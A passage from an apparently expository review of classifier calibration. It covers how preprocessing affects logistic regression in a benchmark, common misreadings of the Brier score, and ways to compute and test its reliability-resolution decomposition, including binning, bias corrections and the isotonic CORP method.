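Integer codes hurt logistic regression more than they hurt decision trees. Suppose an insurer's data contain three equally common jobs, coded clerk = 0, driver = 1 and nurse = 2, and the shares of people who make a claim are 10%, 30% and 10%. Logistic regression has one weight for the job code, so its log-odds must change by the same amount from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 2. The best-fitting weight is zero, and the model predicts 0.167 for everyone. This is the class-prior model, which has perfect calibration and no resolution. With a separate 0-or-1 feature for each job, logistic regression would predict 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. A decision tree can make those predictions from the integer codes, because two splits isolate the drivers.

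Replacing missing values with zeros causes a similar problem. A patient with no recorded blood pressure gets a reading of 0, which is further from normal than any living patient's. A decision tree can split these patients off, but logistic regression has to use one weight both for them and for real differences in blood pressure.

Scaling matters less for logistic regression than for an SVM. Without a penalty on large weights, it would not matter in principle, because the weights can adjust to the units. But scikit-learn's logistic regression applies such a penalty by default, which restrains features with small numerical values more than features with large ones. Its default algorithm also stops after at most 100 steps, which can leave it well short of the best weights on badly scaled data. This may have happened in the study, but that is again an inference.

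The AUC ranks fit this account. Apart from the class-prior model, the four classifiers with the worst AUC ranks are k-nearest neighbours, the SVM, the multilayer perceptron and logistic regression. In their standard forms, all four depend on the units of the features. Naive Bayes and linear discriminant analysis are just as old and simple but are essentially unaffected by units, and both rank better.

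Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis share the same kind of formula, and both had the same integer codes and zeros, so the codes and zeros cannot easily explain the gap between them. Linear discriminant analysis calculates its weights directly, with no penalty and no limit on the number of steps. Scaling, the penalty or an early stop is therefore a likely cause of the gap, though the two methods also estimate their weights differently.

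Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that their study lacks hyperparameter tuning and model-specific preprocessing, which are known to improve performance, and that it doesn't test for statistical significance. They write that a comparison claiming to find the best method would have to apply each model optimally. Their conclusions about recalibration methods depend less on the protocol, since each recalibrated classifier is compared with its original version. The grid ranks the classifiers against each other, so its results depend much more on the protocol.

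The tasks came from *TabArena*, which evaluates models differently. It ran 16 models in curated, well-implemented pipelines and reports that the validation method and ensembling both markedly influenced the results. It repeated its cross-validation ten times on datasets with fewer than 2,500 cases and three times on larger ones, while Manokhin and Grønhaug ran theirs once.

Careful data preparation would probably not have fully corrected logistic regression's low resolution. In Prati and Johari's Yeast experiment, where every feature had the same range, it still had only about 80% of random forest's resolution. That experiment had no categorical features to miscode, but it also had no tuned penalty or added interactions. No comparable experiment has measured the SVM's resolution directly on prepared data, so we can't yet separate the method's own weakness from the protocol's effect.

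### Whether the robustness checks answer these objections

Manokhin's several checks on the grid address different concerns from the ones above. His bootstrap intervals, at most 0.8 of a rank either way, cannot reveal a handicap that was present in all 150 runs. They would also be too narrow if the bootstrap treated the runs as independent, because the runs come from only 30 datasets and any two training sets from the same dataset share three quarters of their cases.

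The check that replaces AUC with resolution has the same limitation. It shows that the choice of metric hardly matters, but an SVM that cannot use most of its features will score badly on both metrics.

Using a fixed boundary on the calibration axis, an average |Z| of 1.96, moved only random forest. Unlike the median, this boundary doesn't depend on which classifiers are compared. But it still uses |Z|, so near-constant predictions pass it easily. It also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of miscalibration, because the same errors give a |Z| that grows with the square root of the number of cases. Model B's errors give a |Z| of about 2.5 on 100 cases, 7.9 on 1,000 and 25 on 10,000. The study's test folds span roughly this range of sizes, so the average |Z| depends heavily on the largest datasets.

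The figure is also lenient, because it is the cut-off for a single test, whereas a calibrated classifier's |Z| would average 0.8 or less. CatBoost passes even though the test rejects its calibration on 40% of the pairs.

Manokhin has no absolute boundary for the discrimination axis and instead points to a natural gap in the AUC ranks, between TabM at 10.44 and ExtraTrees at 11.21. That gap is 0.77, smaller than the widest bootstrap margin and several other gaps in the same list. The largest gap in the middle of the list is 2.06, between linear discriminant analysis at 12.15 and RealMLP at 14.21. Placing the boundary there would move ExtraTrees and linear discriminant analysis into the high-discrimination half.

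Logistic regression and the SVM, with AUC ranks of 15.34 and 16.67, would stay on the same side of any reasonable boundary, so the doubt about them concerns the protocol. Manokhin used ranks to match the original study and suggests adding measures of effect size in later work. The most informative addition would be a second run with standardised features, separate 0-or-1 features for categories, and tuned penalties, with results reported as differences in AUC and resolution.

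## How is a good Brier score misread?

The same Brier score can come from an excellent model on one dataset and from a model that ignores every feature on another. Whether 0.1 or 0.2 is "respectable", as Manokhin describes the scores of logistic regression and the SVM, therefore depends on the dataset. Many misreadings come from assuming a fixed scale, and others come from treating the total score as if it were only its reliability term.

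### Small scores

The score runs from 0 to 1, so 0.0099 looks superb. At a base rate of 1%, it is exactly what the class-prior model gets, since 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give 0.09 for this case, which is the figure for a base rate of 10%.)

When positives are rare, a good model's Brier score is barely better than that of a model that predicts the base rate for every case. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are positive. Predicting 1% for every case gives a Brier score of 0.0099. A better model predicts 10% for a group of 500 cases that contains 50 of the positives, and 0.53% for the rest. It is calibrated, and its top 5% of cases contain half of the positives, but its score is 0.0095. Both scores round to 0.01. Flores and colleagues saw this in breast cancer data, where three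 models with AUCs of 0.574, 0.601 and 0.606 all scored 0.0263.

*Development and External Validation of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Score* describes a Brier score of 0.15 as acceptable calibration for a tool that predicts when a stent will fail after weight-loss surgery. If 18% of the stents had failed, a model that gave every patient an 18% risk would also have scored about 0.15, so the score is hard to judge without the failure rate.

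The Brier skill score puts the base rate into the measure:

skill = 1 − Brier / uncertainty = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

It is 0 for the class-prior model and negative for anything worse. Van Calster and colleagues list "scaled Brier score" and "Index of Prediction Accuracy" as other names for it. For the 1,000 patients with a base rate of 0.2, it gives these values:

| Model | Brier score | Brier skill score |
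|---|---|---|
| Class-prior model | 0.16 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.1575 | 1.6% |
| Model B | 0.15885 | 0.7% |
| Model B after perfect recalibration | 0.1276 | 20% |
| True probabilities | 0.1242 | 22% |

Model A's skill is only 1.6%, which is weak. A skill of 100% would require every prediction to be 0 or 1 and correct, which the features in this example do not allow. Even the true probabilities reach only 22%, so Model A's skill should be compared with that figure. On real data, nobody knows the best achievable skill.

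*Early Risk Stratification for 30-Day Mortality After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* interprets its model's Brier score correctly, by comparing it with a baseline. The model scored 0.186, which the paper reports as a 15% improvement over the score of about 0.22 from predicting the 68% death rate for every patient.

On a single dataset, the skill score divides every Brier score by the same number, so it ranks models in the same order as the Brier score. It fixes the scale but still mixes calibration error with resolution.

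### A low score as proof of calibration

Calibration error is only one part of the Brier score, but the literature often treats the two as the same. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes lower scores as "meaning that the model is well calibrated". *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) equates a score of 0 with perfect calibration and 1 with complete miscalibration. On that reading, the class-prior model, which scores 0.25 at a base rate of 50%, would be a quarter of the way to complete miscalibration, even though its calibration error is zero.

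Applied papers also treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration alone. *Targeted stool metabolomics suggests exploratory catecholamine- and tryptophan-linked metabolic features*, a study of autism, states that "Lower Brier scores indicate better calibration" and ranks models on calibration by scores from 0.203 to 0.311. *Uncovering the determinants of infant and toddler childcare demand* describes its logistic regression as the most poorly calibrated model, citing a Brier score of 0.2288, against 0.1429 for a random forest. But a perfectly calibrated logistic regression could score 0.2288 if it had little resolution and the base rate were between about 36% and 64%. We cannot tell from the score alone whether the model's probabilities were wrong or merely uninformative.

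Simson, Dutta and Bui (2026), in *MS-MLB*, built the confusion into a ranking. Their benchmark tests how well models detect multiple sclerosis from blood samples, and it combines several measures into a score out of 100. Ten of the points are for calibration, which they calculate as 10 × (1 − Brier score), and they draw no calibration curve. Gradient boosting, with a Brier score of 0.050, earns 9.5 of these points. About 69% of the people in the data have the disease, so the class-prior model would score 0.215 and earn 7.9 points, despite being perfectly calibrated. (The final test set has only 29 people, too few to measure calibration well by any method.)

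Hoessly counts this among five common misconceptions about the score and tests them in simulations. Each simulation drew true probabilities from a known distribution, generated outcomes from them, and scored predictions with known errors. Each setting used 300 or 1,000 cases and was repeated 5,000 times. Raising every prediction by 0.1 worsens the expected score exactly as much as randomly moving each prediction up or down by 0.1, even though the constant shift makes the average prediction 0.1 too high and the random one leaves it about right.

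Hoessly also gives an example with two cases. In the first setting, the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, and a model that predicts exactly those has an expected score of 0.21. In the second, the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Predictions of 0.4 and 1 overestimate both risks by 0.2, yet their expected score is 0.20, which is better only because the second pair of events is easier to predict. The paper uses 0.445 instead of 0.4 and reports a score of 0.2, but the formula gives 0.21, a tie.

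### Good calibration as proof of informative probabilities

The opposite error is to conclude from a good calibration curve that the probabilities are informative. Model A's curve is perfect, but its skill is 1.6%.

Part of the trouble is that "calibrated" has several meanings. Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels. Mean calibration is calibration in the large, and weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread on average. A calibration curve tests for moderate calibration, which Model A has. Strong calibration, which they consider unachievable in practice, requires the predictions to match the event frequency for every combination of features. A patient who hears "your risk is 15%" will probably assume strong calibration, which Model A lacks because it ignores the scan.

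One recommended plot shows the predicted probabilities of the positive and negative cases separately, which would make Model A's poor separation of the two groups obvious. Model A's predictions average 0.213 for patients with the disease and 0.197 for those without it, so the two distributions nearly coincide. After recalibration, Model B's averages are 0.362 and 0.160. For a calibrated model, the gap between the averages equals the Brier skill score, but miscalibration can widen the gap. Model B's gap is 0.34 before recalibration.

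### Scores from different datasets

Brier scores of 0.10 on one dataset and 0.15 on another do not show that the first model is better, even if both datasets have the same base rate. Hoessly compares three populations in which half of the cases are positive. A model that predicts every true probability exactly has an expected score of 0.25 if those probabilities are all 0.5, 0.167 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0 if they are all 0 or 1. Adding random errors of up to 0.1 to the predictions in the evenly spread population raises the score to 0.17, which is still better than the perfect model's 0.25 in the first population.

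The three perfect models would still differ if their Brier scores were converted to skill scores, which would be 0, 33% and 100%. Hoessly advises against comparing scaled scores across datasets for this reason.

The comparison is even more misleading when the base rates also differ, as they did for Yates's two diagnosticians. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) tests disease predictions on hospital records in which 12.64% of the hypertension labels and 0.89% of the lupus labels are positive. The class-prior model would score 0.110 for hypertension and 0.0088 for lupus. The base rate can also change while the questions stay fixed. *PredictaBoard* (2025) measures how well one can predict which questions a language model will answer correctly, so the base rate is the language model's accuracy. Always predicting that accuracy scores 0.25 for a language model that is right half the time and 0.09 for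 one that is right 90% of the time.

Reviews of medical research are especially prone to this misreading because they compare studies. *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* (Liao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Brier scores from different studies by their median and range, under the heading of calibration. It also reports that about 5% to 7% of adults develop persistent use after general surgery, and more than 10% after trauma, spinal and orthopaedic procedures. Always predicting the base rate would score between 0.048 and 0.065 in the first group and more than 0.09 in the second. The spread of scores across these studies is therefore weak evidence of which models are better.

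### Scores close to the uncertainty term

No better model than Model A exists at the second clinic described earlier, which never recorded the scans. Model A still looks useless there, because its Brier score is 0.1575 and a constant prediction scores 0.16.

An advantage this small can disappear by chance. If we draw 300 patients from that clinic, Model A scores worse than the sample's uncertainty term about one time in five, even though every probability it predicts is correct. With 1,000 patients, this happens about 3% of the time. In Hoessly's simulations with 300 cases, the perfect model's median advantage over the uncertainty term was very small, and in the worst 5% of samples it was around zero or negative. Samples of this size are common. In the 2019 review of clinical prediction models, a quarter of the studies had 353 patients or fewer.

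A third possibility is an informative model with poorly calibrated probabilities, such as Model B, whose skill of 0.7% is even lower than Model A's. Computing the resolution separately would show that the model is informative.

### What the score does measure

On a single dataset, the expected Brier score is the average squared distance between a model's probabilities and the true ones, plus an amount that no model can change. In expectation, the score therefore ranks models by that distance, and it does penalise low resolution. The average squared distance is 0.0358 for the class-prior model, 0.0347 for Model B and 0.0333 for Model A, so Model A's raw probabilities are slightly closer to the truth than Model B's.

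That ranking applies only to the current predictions. Recalibration would reverse it by cutting Model B's distance to 0.0034 and leaving Model A's unchanged.

Model A's lead over Model B also holds only on average. The lead is 0.00135, while the standard error of the difference on 1,000 randomly drawn patients is about 0.009, so Model B would score better on about 44% of such samples. The lead would reach two standard errors only with nearly 200,000 patients. Hoessly recommends reporting bootstrap intervals, which would show how uncertain such a small lead is.

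The Brier score, which uses squared distance, is also only one of several proper scoring rules. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out that these rules can rank the same models differently, and they do so here. Log-loss is 0.493 for Model A and 0.445 for Model B, so Model B is clearly better on log-loss without any recalibration.

A forecast that most people would reject can get a better Brier score than a more reasonable one. Hoessly repeats an example from the statistician Stephen Jewson, in which an event has a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0 has an expected score of 0.10, while a forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.1125. The forecast of 0 gets the better, lower score even though it rules the event out, because 0 is closer to 10% than 25% is.

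### Whether a good score means a useful model

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares two tests for a disease that is fatal if missed and easy to treat if found, with a base rate of 20%. One test has a sensitivity of 95% (it detects 95% of the patients who are ill) and a specificity of 50% (it clears half of those who are healthy). The other has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. A doctor would want the more sensitive test, but the Brier score favours the more specific one.

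They compared the score with net benefit, which starts from the risk t at which treatment becomes worthwhile:

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × t/(1 − t)

Using a threshold of 5% means counting a missed case as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The table gives their results for the two tests and for treating everyone or no one.

| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score limited to 5–20% |
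|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 | 0.12 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.18 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

A test result of 0 or 1 may not be a calibrated probability, so Assel and colleagues also scored the tests after replacing each result with the observed risk among patients who got it. The specific test still had the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139. It therefore also has the higher resolution, and splitting the score into its parts would not have led to the right choice.

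The Brier score gives equal weight to every treatment threshold from 0 to 1. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk exceeds c, where treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c and missing an ill one incurs a loss of 1 − c. An ill patient with prediction p goes untreated at every threshold above p, and adding up the loss over those thresholds gives (1 − p)²/2. A healthy patient gets treated at every threshold below p, which adds up to p²/2. These are half the squared errors, so the Brier score is twice the average loss over all thresholds. In this example, the sensitive test is better at thresholds below 20%, and the specific test is better at the rest, which carry four fifths of the weight. They include thresholds such as 60%, which few doctors would use when treating a fatal disease with a mild drug.

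Assel and colleagues use the Brier score themselves to compare versions of a model early in development, but they object to recommending a model for clinical use because of its score. They cite a study of fertility treatment in which researchers chose models by Brier score and then suggested that doctors use them to set doses.

Later work has mostly accepted the criticism and tried to repair the score. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss at each threshold as a "Brier curve". The area under this curve is the Brier score. The paper shows that the curve and net benefit rank the same model best at any single threshold. They can disagree only when someone adds up results across thresholds.

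Flores and colleagues average the loss only between the lowest and highest thresholds that anyone would sensibly use, after moving every prediction outside that range to its nearest end. The last column of the table gives their result for thresholds from 5% to 20%, with the sensitive test now first. The order matches that of net benefit at 5% except for the position of treating everyone, which does badly at thresholds near 20%. Their results for the four continuous prediction models in the same study are less convincing. A model that underestimates risk gets a better ordinary Brier score (0.15) than the one labelled well calibrated (0.17), which should not happen with a million simulated patients and identical rankings.

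Flores and colleagues' breast cancer example shows how much the range of thresholds can matter. Guidelines disagree on whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of the four models in the example was trained specifically for a threshold of 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was 0.0415, far worse than the other three models' 0.0263, but between 1.66% and 3% it had the lowest cost, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

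Zhu and colleagues replace the fixed range of thresholds with a smooth set of weights and split the weighted score into calibration and discrimination. Flores and colleagues object that doctors can't easily specify how tightly their thresholds cluster, which such weights require. The effect of weighting all thresholds equally also depends on the units used to measure benefit. *The continuous net benefit* uses different units from Flores and colleagues, so its equal weights reproduce the likelihood that logistic regression maximises.

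A model with a poor score can still be useful. The model for the event with a 1% base rate had a skill of only 4%. With a treatment threshold of 5%, a doctor using it would treat the 500 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 50 of whom are ill. The net benefit is 0.0026, compared with zero for treating no one and −0.042 for treating everyone.

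## How should the decomposition be computed, and how far can it be trusted?

The split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty was exact for Models A and B because each outputs only two different probabilities, so every group has 500 cases. Most classifiers give almost every case its own probability. Grouping by equal predictions then leaves one case per group, and the event frequency in each group is that case's outcome, 0 or 1. The reliability term becomes the whole Brier score, and the resolution equals the uncertainty, its highest possible value. This happens even if the predicted probabilities are random numbers.

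Useful estimates therefore have to group cases with similar predictions, and the result depends on how. Eight cases are enough to see the problem:

| Prediction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score is 0.2, the base rate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.25.

### Bins

The usual method divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal-width bins and uses each bin's average prediction in Murphy's formula in place of a group's shared prediction. For the eight cases, changing the number of bins completely changes the result.

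| Number of bins | Reliability | Resolution | Reliability − resolution + uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.0133 | 0.0208 | 0.2425 |
| 4 | 0.0725 | 0.125 | 0.1975 |
| One per case | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

With two bins the model looks perfectly calibrated, and with four it has a large calibration error.

An example with only eight cases exaggerates the effect, but it also appears in real data. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots observed frequencies against predictions for 92 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and the diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins look very different. Bins with equal numbers of cases are also unstable, typically because several cases share a prediction that falls on the edge of a bin. A later paper by Dimitriadis and colleagues quotes a warning from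 a review by Arrieta-Ibarra and others that the free choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", whether on purpose or not.

The last column of the table has a separate problem. Except with one bin per case, the three terms don't add up to the Brier score of 0.2. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, explain the gap. Predictions vary inside a bin, and the three terms ignore that variation. The exact formula has two more terms:

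Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

The within-bin variance measures how much the predictions differ within each bin. The within-bin covariance, which includes a factor of 2, is positive if the higher predictions in a bin tend to have positive outcomes. With three bins, the two terms are 0.0075 and 0.05, and 0.2425 + 0.0075 − 0.05 = 0.2.

The two within-bin terms can be large when there are few bins. Stephenson and his co-authors used 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, but with a single bin the three-term sum is 0.25, the score of a constant forecast. The three-term sum is the Brier score the forecasts would get if each were replaced by its bin's average prediction. Stephenson and his co-authors recommend adding the within-bin terms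 to the resolution, and they found that this "generalized resolution" depended much less on the bins. The generalized resolution must still rise whenever the estimated reliability term rises, because the Brier score and the uncertainty stay fixed.

### Small-sample bias

Even with sensible bins, the estimates are biased. Suppose a bin contains nₖ of the N cases, all with the same prediction and the same true event frequency πₖ. The observed frequency varies around πₖ by chance, with variance πₖ(1 − πₖ)/nₖ. This variance adds to the expected squared gap between prediction and frequency, even if the prediction is exactly right. The bin has a weight of nₖ/N, so nₖ cancels, and the total excess is

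(1/N) Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ)

Each bin contributes to the excess, however few cases it contains, so more bins mean more apparent miscalibration.

Resolution has the same excess, minus b(1 − b)/N, because the observed base rate also varies by chance. The estimate is usually too high, but it can be too low if the bins separate the cases very well, as with two bins whose true frequencies are 0.05 and 0.95. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, find that the standard method overestimates reliability, underestimates uncertainty, and can err in either direction on resolution. They prove that no decomposition is unbiased, but propose one with less bias.

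Their correction estimates the excess from the observed frequencies, as

(1/N) Σ fₖ(1 − fₖ) × nₖ/(nₖ − 1)

over all bins with at least two cases. It subtracts this from both reliability and resolution, then adds b(1 − b)/(N − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty, where b is the observed base rate. The sum of the three terms does not change.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on 100 simulated samples of 250 forecasts each, with a known reliability of 0.0338 and a known resolution of 0.0292. The standard estimates of both terms were too high by 0.0032 on average. After the correction, the average errors were −0.0012 for reliability and −0.0003 for resolution. But the reliability estimate had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across samples, with or without the correction, which is about four times the bias that the correction is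 meant to remove.

The correction matters most for well-calibrated models, whose true reliability term is small. When Siegert scored ten years of daily forecasts of unusually warm days in Dresden, the correction cut the reliability term from 0.00091 to 0.00041, so more than half of the apparent miscalibration was probably noise. Resolution changed only from 0.0542 to 0.0537.

The correction fails when bins contain very few cases. For the eight cases in four bins, it changes the reliability from 0.0725 to −0.0525, but a true reliability term cannot be negative. Ferro and Fricker recommend a modification for such estimates, and Siegert extends it to impossible values of the other two terms.

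### Why near-constant predictions look better calibrated

The excess grows with the number of occupied bins, so binned measures give better scores to models whose predictions all fall into one bin. The most common binned measure in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the absolute gap between mean prediction and observed frequency across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

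Suppose a near-constant model predicts 0.48 for five cases, two of them positive, and 0.52 for five others, three of them positive. With five bins of width 0.2, all ten predictions fall into the middle bin, where the average prediction and the event frequency are both 0.5, so the ECE is zero.

An informative model predicts 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for two cases each, and we suppose these are the true probabilities. The two cases at 0.1 are both negative, the two at 0.9 are both positive, and each pair in between has one positive. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.12. No other outcomes could have given a lower ECE, because two cases can only have an event frequency of 0, 0.5 or 1, none of which matches 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. The informative model's Brier score is 0.17, compared with 0.246 for the near-constant one.

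This disadvantage shrinks slowly with more data. With 200 cases and ten equally full bins, a model that gives the true probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 has an average ECE of about 0.07. A model that correctly predicts 0.5 for everyone averages about 0.03, and its ECE is exactly zero if the test set has the same base rate as the training data. This must have helped the class-prior model take first place on the binned calibration index in Manokhin and Grønhaug's benchmark. Spiegelhalter's Z has the same weakness when the two base rates match.

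### The isotonic method

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed a method called CORP that chooses the bins automatically. The name stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which fits the rising step function of isotonic regression.

1. Sort the cases by prediction.
2. Start with each case's outcome as its recalibrated value. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, pool the two neighbours and give both their average. Repeat until the values never fall. (Cases with equal predictions start out pooled.)
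3. Compute the Brier scores of the original predictions, the recalibrated values and a constant prediction of the base rate.
4. Miscalibration (MCB) is the original score minus the recalibrated score. Discrimination (DSC) is the constant prediction's score minus the recalibrated score. Uncertainty (UNC) is the constant prediction's score.

In the eight cases, the positive outcome at 0.2 comes before the negative one at 0.3, so the two pool to an average of 1/2. The outcome at 0.4 is 0, which is lower than 1/2, so it joins the pool and the average falls to 1/3. The outcomes at 0.6 and 0.7 are also in the wrong order and pool to 1/2. The other outcomes keep their original values.

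| Prediction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrated value | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The squared errors of the recalibrated values add up to 2/3 in the pool of three and 1/2 in the pool of two, and the other cases have none. The recalibrated Brier score is 1.1667/8 = 0.1458. Hence

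MCB = 0.2 − 0.1458 = 0.0542

DSC = 0.25 − 0.1458 = 0.1042

and 0.0542 − 0.1042 + 0.25 = 0.2, with nothing left over. MCB and DSC can never be negative, and two analysts with the same data will get the same numbers. If the event frequency never falls as the prediction rises, as with Models A and B, the terms equal Murphy's.

Requiring that the isotonic fit never decrease affects what counts as discrimination. A classifier that gets every case backwards has the greatest possible resolution under Murphy's formula, but its isotonic fit is flat, so its DSC is zero. This is closer to what most people mean by discrimination. Prati and Johari prove that the isotonic terms are never larger than the terms computed from groups of equal predictions.

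In simulations, CORP estimated the true event frequencies more accurately than binning in nearly every setting. The exception was a low-resolution model, whose true event frequency hardly changed with its predictions. For that model, binning with very few bins was slightly more accurate.

### The optimism of the isotonic fit

CORP scores its steps on the same outcomes it fitted them to, so the recalibrated score is better than the steps would achieve on new cases. This makes both MCB and DSC too high. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes this point about empirical decompositions in general, and concludes that an assessment based only on the empirical terms will be misleading.

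In an insurance example from *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), the true miscalibration was 1.2274 on the scale of the loss function used there, and the isotonic estimate was 1.2591. An alternative formula, which measures the distance between the original and the recalibrated predictions, gave 0.9934. The two formulas agree in an infinite population but not on a sample. For the eight cases, the average squared distance is only 0.0167, compared with an MCB of 0.0542, so an analyst should state which formula was used to calculate a reported miscalibration.

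A DSC of 0.1042, against an uncertainty of 0.25, is weak evidence of discrimination when it comes from only eight cases, four of them positive. Of the 70 ways to arrange the positives among the cases, 12 give a DSC at least this high, so a model that ranked the cases at random would do as well about 17% of the time.

This check extends to any sample size. If a model gives n cases different predictions in random order, its average DSC under the Brier score is

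b(1 − b)(Hₙ − 1)/(n − 1), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

At a base rate of 0.2, that comes to 0.0039 for 200 cases, 0.0010 for 1,000 and 0.00014 for 10,000. Model A's true resolution is 0.0025, so on a test set of 200 cases a random ranking would, on average, appear to separate cases better than Model A really does. Model A's own estimate is inflated by less than 0.001, because the model outputs only two values. Comparing two low-resolution models takes thousands of cases.

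The excess grows so slowly because the fit uses few steps when the predictions are uninformative. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1954 result that the expected number of steps is then on the order of log n. It also proves that n yes-or-no outcomes can produce at most about 0.88 × n^(2/3) steps, or roughly 90 for 1,000 cases.

Fitting the steps on half of the test cases and scoring them on the other half avoids the optimism, but the estimate is noisier and MCB and DSC can be negative.

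In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) prefer to recalibrate with a straight line, which has only two parameters and therefore overfits less. On the eight cases, a straight line gives an MCB of 0.0021 and a DSC of 0.0521, half the isotonic figure. The model looked noticeably miscalibrated under CORP, but with the straight line it looks almost perfectly calibrated. With so little data, neither result is very trustworthy. The isotonic fit is more useful when there is plenty of data, because it can detect distortions of any rising shape, including some that a straight line misses.

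### Intervals and tests

A bootstrap interval shows how much the terms would vary between test sets. One draws as many cases as the test set contains, with replacement, and repeats the whole calculation on them, including the pooling. After doing this perhaps 1,000 times, one takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two models, one uses the same draws for both and looks at the differences between their terms.

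These intervals do not remove the optimism, because each repetition refits the steps to its own outcomes. They also cannot show that a model has any discrimination, since DSC is never below zero. To test for discrimination, one can shuffle the outcomes many times and see how often the DSC is at least as high as the observed one, as in the count of 70 arrangements.

The equivalent test for calibration simulates outcomes as if the predictions were correct, so a case with a prediction of 0.3 becomes positive with probability 0.3. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) does this 1,000 times for a test set of 50,000 cases and compares the observed miscalibration with the simulated values. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan use the same kind of simulation to draw bands around the diagonal of their diagrams. In their simulations, the 90% bands had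 roughly the right coverage or were slightly too wide.

Neither test compares two models, but Dimitriadis and Puke derive tests of whether two forecasts have equal miscalibration or equal discrimination, using their straight-line version of the terms. They applied these tests to US inflation forecasts from professional economists and a consumer survey. The professionals usually scored better, but typically not significantly so. Splitting the scores showed that the two groups had similar calibration, while the professionals had significantly better discrimination. The total score had combined this real difference in discrimination with noise in the miscalibration term.

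### Plots of discrimination against miscalibration

With many models to compare, a plot is easier to read than a table. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each model as a point, with MCB on the horizontal axis and DSC on the vertical one, so the best models are at the top left. Since the Brier score is MCB − DSC + UNC, models with equal scores lie on the same line of slope 1. A model that always predicts the base rate is at the origin, and any model below the line of slope 1 through the origin has a worse Brier score.

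A calibrated model with low resolution lies close to the origin. Model A is at (0, 0.0025), just above the class-prior model. Model B, at (0.031, 0.032), is on almost the same diagonal but much farther up and to the right. Perfect recalibration moves a point horizontally to the left edge, so a point's height shows the best score its model could reach. The organisers' benchmark models for eviction in the Fragile Families Challenge also cluster near the origin.

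The Niamey rain forecasts, with an uncertainty of 0.244, show several positions on such a plot.

| Forecast | MCB | DSC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.266 |
| The same model after statistical correction | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.232 |
| Forecast from past rainfall frequencies | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.234 |
| Logistic regression on past data | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.206 |

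The European model is below the diagonal because it scores worse than a constant forecast, which would score 0.244, yet it discriminates better than the corrected version. The corrected version and the logistic regression have almost the same calibration but very different discrimination. Logistic regression is the best of the four here on all three measures, so the method does not always have low resolution. On 92 days, a random ranking would have an average DSC of about 0.011, so the difference between 0.030 and 0.032 is too small to be meaningful.

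Financial regulation has the same problem. Banks must forecast a loss that they will exceed on only 1% of days, and regulators check these forecasts mainly for calibration. Dimitriadis and Puke compared three methods on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to 2022, using the scoring rule for such forecasts. The simplest method, which reuses the 1% level of the past 250 trading days, was the only one that a standard calibration test did not reject. It had the lowest MCB, at 0.077, but its DSC was 0.543, compared with 1.831 for the best method, and its total score was the worst.

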